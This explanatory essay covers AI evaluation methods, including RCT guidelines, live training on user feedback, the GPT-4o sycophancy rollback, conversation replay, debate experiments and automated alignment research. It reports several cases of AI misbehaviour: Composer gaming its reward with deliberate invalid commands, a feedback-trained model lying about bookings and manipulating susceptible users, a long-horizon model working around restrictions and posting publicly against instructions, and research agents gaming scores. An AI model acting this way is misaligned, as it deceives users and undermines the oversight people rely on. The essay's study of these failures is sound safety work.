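Researchers studying AI use repeat some mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines, most adapted from medicine, psychology and economics. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI studies, but several address faults easy to find in existing trials.

One is contamination, which happens when people in the control group use AI anyway. Another is non-compliance, when people in the AI group don't use it. If a share *a* of the AI group and a share *c* of the control group use AI, and AI helps everyone equally, then

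measured effect = (*a* − *c*) × true effect.

If 80% of the AI group (*a*) and 10% of the control group (*c*) use AI, the trial measures only 70% of the true effect. Detecting the effect then takes about twice as many people, because the required number grows with 1/(*a* − *c*)². For the 1.4-fold improvement, the number would rise from 1,640 people per group to about 3,350.

Active Site blocked AI websites and AI summaries in search results. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues recorded AI use on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. Blocking AI is becoming harder as companies build it into ordinary software.

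The guidelines recommend comparing everyone by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they complied, and estimating the effect on compliers only as a secondary check. Among the 128 people in Hong and colleagues' trial who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of AI users succeeded at growing cells, significantly more than the 62.5% of those without AI. But people decide whether to keep coming, so the two groups of regular attenders may differ in more than their access to AI. If frustrated beginners leave one group sooner, the comparison favours that group.

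*Blinding* means keeping people unaware of who received the treatment, so that their expectations can't affect the result. Drug trials can blind participants with a dummy pill, but people know whether they are using a chatbot, so Active Site instead blinded the scientists who judged the work. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed those from both groups before passing them on. Participants without AI might still have given up sooner because they knew which group they were in. The two groups reported similar effort, which is some reassurance.

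The treatment in an AI trial can also change partway through, which rarely happens in drug trials. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how AI affects human performance, and classed this as a problem specific to language models. Researchers can use one version for the whole trial, which makes clear what they tested, but that version will be old by the end. Active Site added new models during its trial, which kept it closer to real use but made it harder to attribute the result to any one model.

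The guidelines would also tighten the significance threshold for new claims about AI from 5% to 0.5%, to prevent early false results from misleading the field. Detecting the 1.4-fold improvement would then require about 2,780 participants per group instead of 1,640. The median study among the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in total.

### Trials that give answers sooner

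METR's post proposes running a trial every six months, or recruiting participants continuously and giving each new group the latest models. A permanent team would already have a laboratory, ethical approval and a tested procedure, all of which took time to set up in 2025. It would also need a pool of volunteers ready to start. Each volunteer could take part only once, because someone who has spent eight weeks learning to grow cells is no longer a beginner.

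If analysis took one month, a trial run every six months would deliver its results about three months after it started. The latest evidence would then always concern models available three to nine months earlier. A repeat at the 2025 size would reliably detect a rise in success on the core sequence from 6.6% only if the new rate were at least about 22%. This might be enough for the most urgent purpose. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. For an actual repeat in 2026, the forecasters expected only about 7% of AI users to succeed. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site commits to repeating the trial.

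An *adaptive design* lets researchers change a trial according to rules they set in advance. They might stop early if AI users are far ahead, or assign more new participants to the model that looks most helpful. The rules have to correct for repeated testing, because testing for a difference five times at the 5% level raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. Adaptive designs can reduce the number of participants needed, but they save less time when most successes come near the end of the eight weeks.

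Measuring intermediate outcomes could reduce both the number of participants and the time a trial needs. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so a trial needs only 68 people per group to detect a 1.4-fold improvement in that task, and the results arrive before participants finish the full sequence. But early progress may not lead to success. In the DNA assembly task, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last, and only 16% of it completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. A company that had counted only the earlier steps would have overestimated how much the AI helped.

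The fastest option is to predict trial results from written tests, which a new model can finish in hours. Researchers would run both on several generations of models and fit a line such as

ln(*q*/*p*) = *α* + *β* × (test score),

where *q*/*p* is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. They could then estimate the effect of a new model from its score, and use each later trial to correct the line. A single trial gives only one point, which can't determine the slope *β*. At two trials a year, collecting five points would take two years from the first trial to the last, and each point would be uncertain if the trials stayed small. Models also reach the top of most biology tests within months, after which a better model can't get a noticeably higher score. Researchers would have to keep writing harder tests and connect each new one to the old scale.

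*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that would make such predictions easier to check. Developers would state which test results would show that a model has a dangerous ability, which would rule it out, and how long they had to interpret the results before release. If a developer publishes those thresholds before a laboratory trial ends, outsiders can see whether the written tests correctly indicated the risk.

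## Signals from products in use

A company whose product already has millions of users can learn from them without recruiting anyone for a trial. It can learn some things within hours, but some faults take weeks of use to show, and by then the model has already affected the people using it.

### A new version every two hours

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests what a programmer might do next and lets them accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

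Cursor releases the current version of its model to users. The model's behaviour varies somewhat at random, even in similar situations. The company records which suggestions people accept and converts each decision into a reward or penalty. A training program then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely and the penalised behaviour less likely, and Cursor releases the updated model.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance *p* of being accepted, showing it earns on average

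0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model earns the most by making suggestions only when the chance is above 25%, so it learns when to suggest nothing as well as what to suggest.

Each round of training needs users' decisions about the latest version's suggestions, for much the same reason that paid preference labels become outdated. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data. At that pace, a hundred rounds would take about a week, compared with almost two years if each round took a week.

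The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If they used the editor as often as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours, including automatic tests to catch versions that have become worse. In a live comparison of versions, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%. Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but finds people much harder to simulate than computers.

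Composer also learned to exploit the live reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer began deliberately issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

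User feedback will probably slow down as agents take on longer jobs. Composer's users currently react within an hour of an edit, but if an agent runs overnight, users can't judge its finished work until the next morning. Jackson and colleagues expect the rarer feedback to be clearer, because users will be judging a complete result.

Other companies can test more before involving users. *CARE* (2026) describes customer-service agents that improve from failures in live conversations. Each new version is run on a fixed set of simulated cases, and the resulting conversations are inspected, before it is tested against the current version on real customers.

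### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

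According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well in automatic evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

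None of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because its test results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

Part of the problem came from training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

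In a made-up example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training would push the model towards flattery even though the honest answer scores higher on the main reward.

A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the GPT‑4o update. Ratings record what someone thinks of an answer at the time, but the effects of encouraging an impulsive decision may take months to appear. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

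OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early. These checks bring people back into a process that automatic tests and ratings had sped up.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Training a model on user approval can produce worse behavior than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on approval from simulated users. They gave it 128,000 opening situations in which people wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice on a risky action or an opinion about politics. After each round, the training program reinforced conversations with especially good ratings and discouraged those with especially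 bad ones.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, when the booking system returned an error, the model learned to claim it had made the booking, because the simulated customer couldn't see the error and gave a better rating. This could happen with almost any customer, since the cause was missing information rather than gullibility.

In the emotional support conversations, the researchers also tested what would happen if only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions, without a label marking them as gullible, and encouraged them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the highest average rating, because encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%.

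Behaviour this selective is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them, and a test set written without such users in mind may also include none. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about success, but the assistant then learned to talk customers out of booking.

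All the users were simulated, and some of their reactions were unrealistic, so the experiments don't show how often a commercial model would learn to manipulate people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues considered a similar experiment with real users too costly and possibly unethical. Larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training, but all these models are now old. The results show that a rising average rating can hide serious harm to a few users.

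### Failures that appeared during long tasks

Some faults depend more on how long a model works than on how users react. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal release of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Staff saw it take unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, and the company paused access.

Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way to finish the job. Tests designed for shorter tasks gave it less opportunity to do so. Many existing controls also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody had approved.

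OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to keep following instructions during long tasks, where it had done worse. A new monitor examines all of the model's work on a task and can pause it and alert the user. Users can also inspect the model's actions more easily.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. By 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and tests based on past incidents can't show how well the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure.

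Restoring an earlier version of a model can't undo what the model has already done, and even an internal release has affected outsiders. The model posted its method for the NanoGPT speedrun on a public website, although its user had told it to report only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and went on to use it.

### Staged release as an experiment

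A *staged release* gives a model to a small group first, then to larger groups if no serious problem appears. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four increasingly large versions over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the delays allowed time to study the risks and use findings from the smaller versions to decide what to do with the larger ones.

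Companies now often keep the model on their own servers, where they can still correct it, and widen access gradually. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that when access widens gradually, a fault found early may do less harm. This approach depends on keeping the model's files private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose files leaked 12 days after its first hosted release.

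The 3/*r* rule from test driving also applies here. A thousand people having ten conversations a day for two weeks would produce 140,000 conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs about once in 47,000. This assumes that somebody recognises the fault, and ratings alone weren't enough to ensure that with GPT-4o.

Now suppose the company increases the number of users tenfold every two weeks, from 1,000 to 100 million. It reaches 100 million after ten weeks, but by then only 10,000 people have used the model for eight weeks or more. If a harm appears in one in 10,000 people after eight weeks of use, the expected number of cases so far is one, and there is a 37% chance that there have been none. Among 100 million users, the same harm would eventually affect 10,000 people. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* observes that substantial research on social effects takes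 weeks, months or sometimes years.

Early users of a product may differ from later ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, to cover a wider range of uses. The board would also protect outside auditors from losing access when they publish unflattering results.

Privacy choices and product boundaries limit what a company learns even from its own users. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and requests from other companies' software. A fault that mainly affects accountants uploading spreadsheets could therefore be common in practice but absent from the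 data.

### Replaying real conversations

The same OpenAI study tested whether a developer can predict a model's behaviour before anyone uses it. The researchers took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then looked for 20 types of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. After the new model's release, the same grader checked real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

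The researchers compared replaying conversations with OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the older method did so in seven. But in three of the five cases that only the replay got right, neither model had misbehaved in the older tests, so the older method gave no prediction, which counted as a mistake.

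An even simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Replaying conversations did not beat this forecast overall for GPT-5.4. Replaying was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much. The researchers made these forecasts without seeing the results, although they had improved their software after the model's release.

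Across the releases, the predicted rates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that would be a prediction of about 6 or 18. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the prediction for every category would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the measured rate.

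Replaying conversations can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that an automatic search of replayed conversations would have detected it before release. It was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT data, so they couldn't estimate how often the search would miss such cases. The method is more clearly limited in detecting rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts its lower limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of one million.

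Another advantage of real conversations is that a model is less likely to recognise them as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use, it labelled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of examples from traditional evaluations.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased agent repeat a job on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's staff. An AI judge then tried to tell the real runs from the simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, once the imitating model could consult the original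 run, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. This result is weaker evidence than a correct forecast of what agents later did.

Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The method could still help outsiders compare models from different companies.

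Replaying old conversations with a new model tests only its next reply, so it can't show how a person changes after weeks of flattery. The conversations also contain few examples of work that the earlier model couldn't do. If the new model can do that work, the developer has to wait for people to start using it that way.

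## Human judges and participants in alignment research

Some alignment methods work only if people are good enough at judging arguments. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, use the example of *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner, so both systems learn to say whatever convinces the judge. The method's supporters hope that a lie will convince fewer judges than the truth when an equally capable opponent can expose the lie. This depends partly on how people reason, so researchers can't test it by studying AI systems alone.

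Suppose one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports but can still follow the exchange and dismiss the objection. If the judge instead accepts any argument that confirms a prejudice, the same training will make the systems good at producing such arguments.

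Irving and Askell suspected that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and makes errors worse below it. They didn't know which side of the threshold people are on. AI systems couldn't yet debate in ordinary language, so they proposed experiments in which people played the debaters too. In one informal trial, two experts argued about theoretical computer science, and the layperson judging them believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert hadn't noticed. In a second debate, Irving and Askell fixed this by letting the judge ask questions.

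### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Debate is one of several scalable oversight methods, which are meant to let people supervise systems with more knowledge than they have. Another method splits a hard question into easier ones that a person can check. These methods are difficult to test because researchers can't tell whether a method led the judge to the right answer unless someone can verify that answer.

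*Sandwiching* gets round this by using tasks on which the AI system knows more than one group of people but less than another. Non-experts supervise the system with the method under test, and researchers then compare their answers with those of experts. If non-experts score *u* without help and *a* with the method, and experts score *e*, the method closes this share of the gap:

(*a* − *u*) / (*e* − *u*).

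In a 2022 test by Bowman and others, people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well on these questions mainly by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. This strategy gives no gain over the model alone once the model can answer every question its supervisors can.

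### Debates about stories the judge hasn't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports the kind of experiment that Irving and Askell had proposed. Nineteen people at New York University, most of them experienced competitive debaters, took turns as debaters and judges in 413 sessions between February and August 2023. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that only the debaters had read. The debaters could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

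The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. They also tried both methods with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the test with stronger AI debaters. For each turn, a model wrote 16 possible arguments, and another model picked the most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 human judges, kept the best 21 after a training and test phase, and collected over 1,000 hours of their work. They also used language models as judges.

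| Study | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy with debate | With consultancy | Without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | About 50% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | About 50% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

People who have read the stories get about 89% of such questions right, so debate closed nearly all of the gap in Khan's study, while consultancy closed about 60% of it. As debate's supporters had hoped, Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

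The judges' confidence was less impressive. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge who gives the right answer 90% after two extra rounds scores −0.25, and one who gives it 5% at the same point scores −4.4. Saying 50% at the start, without hearing anyone, scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and below −1 in the other three conditions, so in those they would have done better by not listening. They were right most of the time, but their confident mistakes and the extra rounds cost them more than they gained.

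### What later studies found

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate and consultancy on COVID-19, a subject on which the judges already had opinions. The judges held either mainstream or sceptical views, and the study collected 448 sessions of each method. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy in both groups, though it helped people with mainstream views more.

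Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic adviser, one that is usually right. They gave 192 people four questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's answer was right for three of the four, and participants knew it was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all its answers. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, a very short form of debate. This didn't clearly improve their accuracy overall, though it helped when the model was wrong.

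Beating blind trust gets harder as models improve. If a model is right a share *m* of the time, and a judge wrongly rejects a share *f* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, the judge does better than blind trust only if

(1 − *m*) × *c* > *m* × *f*.

A judge who wrongly rejects 3% of a model's right answers must correct more than 9% of its wrong ones to be more accurate than blind trust if the model is right 75% of the time, and more than 57% if it is right 95% of the time. Missing one dangerous answer may be much worse than rejecting several good ones, so accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. But an experiment with a consultant who is wrong half the time doesn't test whether a judge can improve on a model that is usually right, because blind trust then scores only 50%.

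In the largest recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half to begin with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group. In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

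The main group's 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit, because that group started well below 50% and random guessing would have raised it to 50%. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it, and they gained 11 and 4 points. Judging by the published percentages, the three groups had about 320 members in total, and their combined accuracy rose from 48% to 59%.

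The later studies support the earlier finding that people judge better after a debate than after hearing one adviser, but Carro's judges still got about two in five questions wrong. They had no software-checked quotations, and many had to give up a belief they already held. In both respects, their task was closer to real supervision than answering a question about an unread story.

### Replacing the human judge with a model

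Many researchers use a weaker language model as the judge instead of a person. Carro and colleagues, for example, collected more than 75,000 judgements from models alongside the 507 from people. Model judges also let researchers train debaters over many rounds. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and others in which such training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. In another study they cite, training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

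The results depend on which model replaces the person. In Carro's study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. A researcher who used only one of these judges could have concluded that debate improves accuracy, has no effect or seriously reduces it.

One reason is that the models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from debate. The researchers tried to imitate mistaken people by instructing models to hold a false belief. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after. But a model that keeps its false belief may be following instructions, unlike a person who fails to change their mind.

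*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied whether debate helps a weaker model label a stronger model's answers for training. According to Carro and colleagues, the study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Models and people can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Suppose a debater can fool people on 20 out of 100 questions and a model judge on 20 of the same 100. If the mistakes are unrelated, only about four of the questions that fool people also fool the model. A researcher who tests with the model alone would miss the other 16 or so. Adding copies of the same model doesn't solve this, because they tend to share its mistakes. When Carro and colleagues increased a panel of Claude Sonnet 4 judges from three to seven, its accuracy didn't clearly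 improve.

Researchers can still use model judges to reject debate formats that fail for obvious reasons and to find arguments worth trying on people. Testing with a model judge is also right for a company that plans to use that same model as its judge. But if people will make the final decision, researchers have to test the chosen format on people, and test it again when the debaters become much more persuasive.

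### Ten failures that AI researchers reduced

Other alignment research already needs little human judgement while it runs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time and shared their results.

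Each fault had three to five public tests, and the agents tried to raise a combined score. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closed 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three tests would have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of zero. The agents therefore had to improve on every test. A method also failed if it significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

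The agents succeeded with all ten faults. Their leading methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, close to the released model's 72%.

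Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, and gave them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. A person might have fixed that after seeing the first result. But having people try 150 methods would have been expensive, because they cost $150 an hour, compared with about $4 for an agent, not counting the computing used for training.

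The work could be automated because a program could score each attempt quickly, but people had chosen what the program measured. Chen and colleagues selected the ten faults, and they and other researchers built and checked the tests. The choice of tests mattered a great deal, because when the agents trained against only one test, their improvements didn't carry over to others. There is also no test for a fault that nobody has noticed, as OpenAI found when staff saw an agent misbehave during long tasks.

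A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They warn that an agent that optimizes harder for a high score might manipulate the tests.

### Which alignment work needs people

Alignment work can go almost as fast as the software runs when its results can be measured automatically. Such work includes repairing known faults and some research on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. For example, a researcher can train a model to conceal a word, then count how often an interpretability tool recovers it. People choose the measure and periodically check that it still measures what they intended.

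Other work needs human judgement about each item, as in debate experiments or deciding what a set of safety tests implies. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task "fuzzy" when it has no clear criteria for success and experts may reasonably disagree about the answer. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. An AI trained on human approval of its research would learn to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

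One such task is combining evidence. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong when it is false, the chance is at least 5%. The studies might look equally convincing in both cases, so someone has to recognise the shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate, as it stands, can combine such evidence correctly, because it breaks a question into parts but provides no method for combining uncertain answers that depend on each other.

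The slowest work concerns what people want and how AI changes them over time. Researchers can survey thousands of people in a day, but they need a year to find out whether those people still endorse their answers after a year with an AI assistant. Testing whether training has lasting effects on judges is also slow. Irving and Askell point out that a short course in probability still improved people's forecasts one to two years later, and researchers would have to wait that long to show that a course for debate judges has equally lasting effects.

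### Whether capability research will pull ahead

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that capability research gets quicker feedback because its targets are usually easy to measure. Alignment researchers most want to know whether a powerful system would do serious harm in use, and nobody can safely find out by letting it try. Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly for this reason. Their five agents tried about 150 methods within two days. If each trial had taken three days, because the fault appeared only during long tasks, the same search would have taken 90 days.

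One reply is that much capability research, such as robot learning and training AI for professional work, also depends on people or the physical world. A company that wants to know whether its agent can finish a three-day job has to wait three days too. Alignment experiments also need fewer human hours. Twenty-five people could do the 1,000 hours of judging in Khan's study in a week, while robot developers collect tens of thousands of hours of recordings.

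The reply shows that the need for human labour alone won't slow alignment more than capability. It is less convincing about AI that improves AI, because a company can automate coding and experiments without first training robots to do physical tasks such as folding shirts. Capability can advance wherever progress is easy to score, but a safety decision also has to account for faults that are hard to measure. More judges won't help with those faults if the judges all make the same mistake or if no expert knows the right answer. Sandwiching also stops working once a model knows more than every available expert.

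The size of the gap is still uncertain. Automated researchers could take over the measurable alignment work and leave people more time for the rest, but nobody has measured what share of the total they could take over. A company can also delay a release while the slower work catches up, though a competitor may not delay its own.

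## How much of past progress depended on human-supplied data

Automated researchers would start from models that have already learned from a great deal of human work. How much more of it they would need depends partly on how much past progress came from human-supplied data. That term covers four inputs that people often confuse. Developers use the existing stock of text, which people wrote for other reasons; pay people to make new data for AI, such as the former bankers' spreadsheets; select better documents from the text they already have; and collect human judgements, such as choices between two answers. Language models could not exist without the stock of text, but software can do most of the selecting.

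### Measuring progress by the computing it saves

Researchers usually count better data as part of software progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques, and measures how much less computing a model needs to reach the same capability. If a given test score took 90 units of computing last year and takes 30 this year, software has become three times as efficient.

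Nobody can observe this efficiency directly, so researchers infer it. In the simplest model,

*C* = *A* × *T*,

where *C* is capability, *T* is the computing used in training, and *A* is whatever accounts for the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares *A* to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't attribute to more labour or capital. The tripling in the example could come from a better training method, cleaner text or thousands of new expert demonstrations, and *A* would triple in every case.

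*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point. It compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well each predicted text from standard collections. It estimated that the computing needed for a given level of accuracy halved about every eight months, with an interval from 5 to 14 months, so efficiency grew nearly threefold a year. At that rate, efficiency would have grown about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while the computing that developers used grew about a million-fold.

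Their model of prediction error, *L*, can be written as

*L* = *c*₁ / (*N* × e^(*at*))^*α* + *c*₂ / (*D* × e^(*bt*))^*β*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of text and *t* is time in years. The other letters are constants that they fitted to the data. If *b* is 0.7, a given amount of text does the work of twice as much text a year later. But *b* rises in the same way whether the text gets better or the model learns more from the same text, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate the two.

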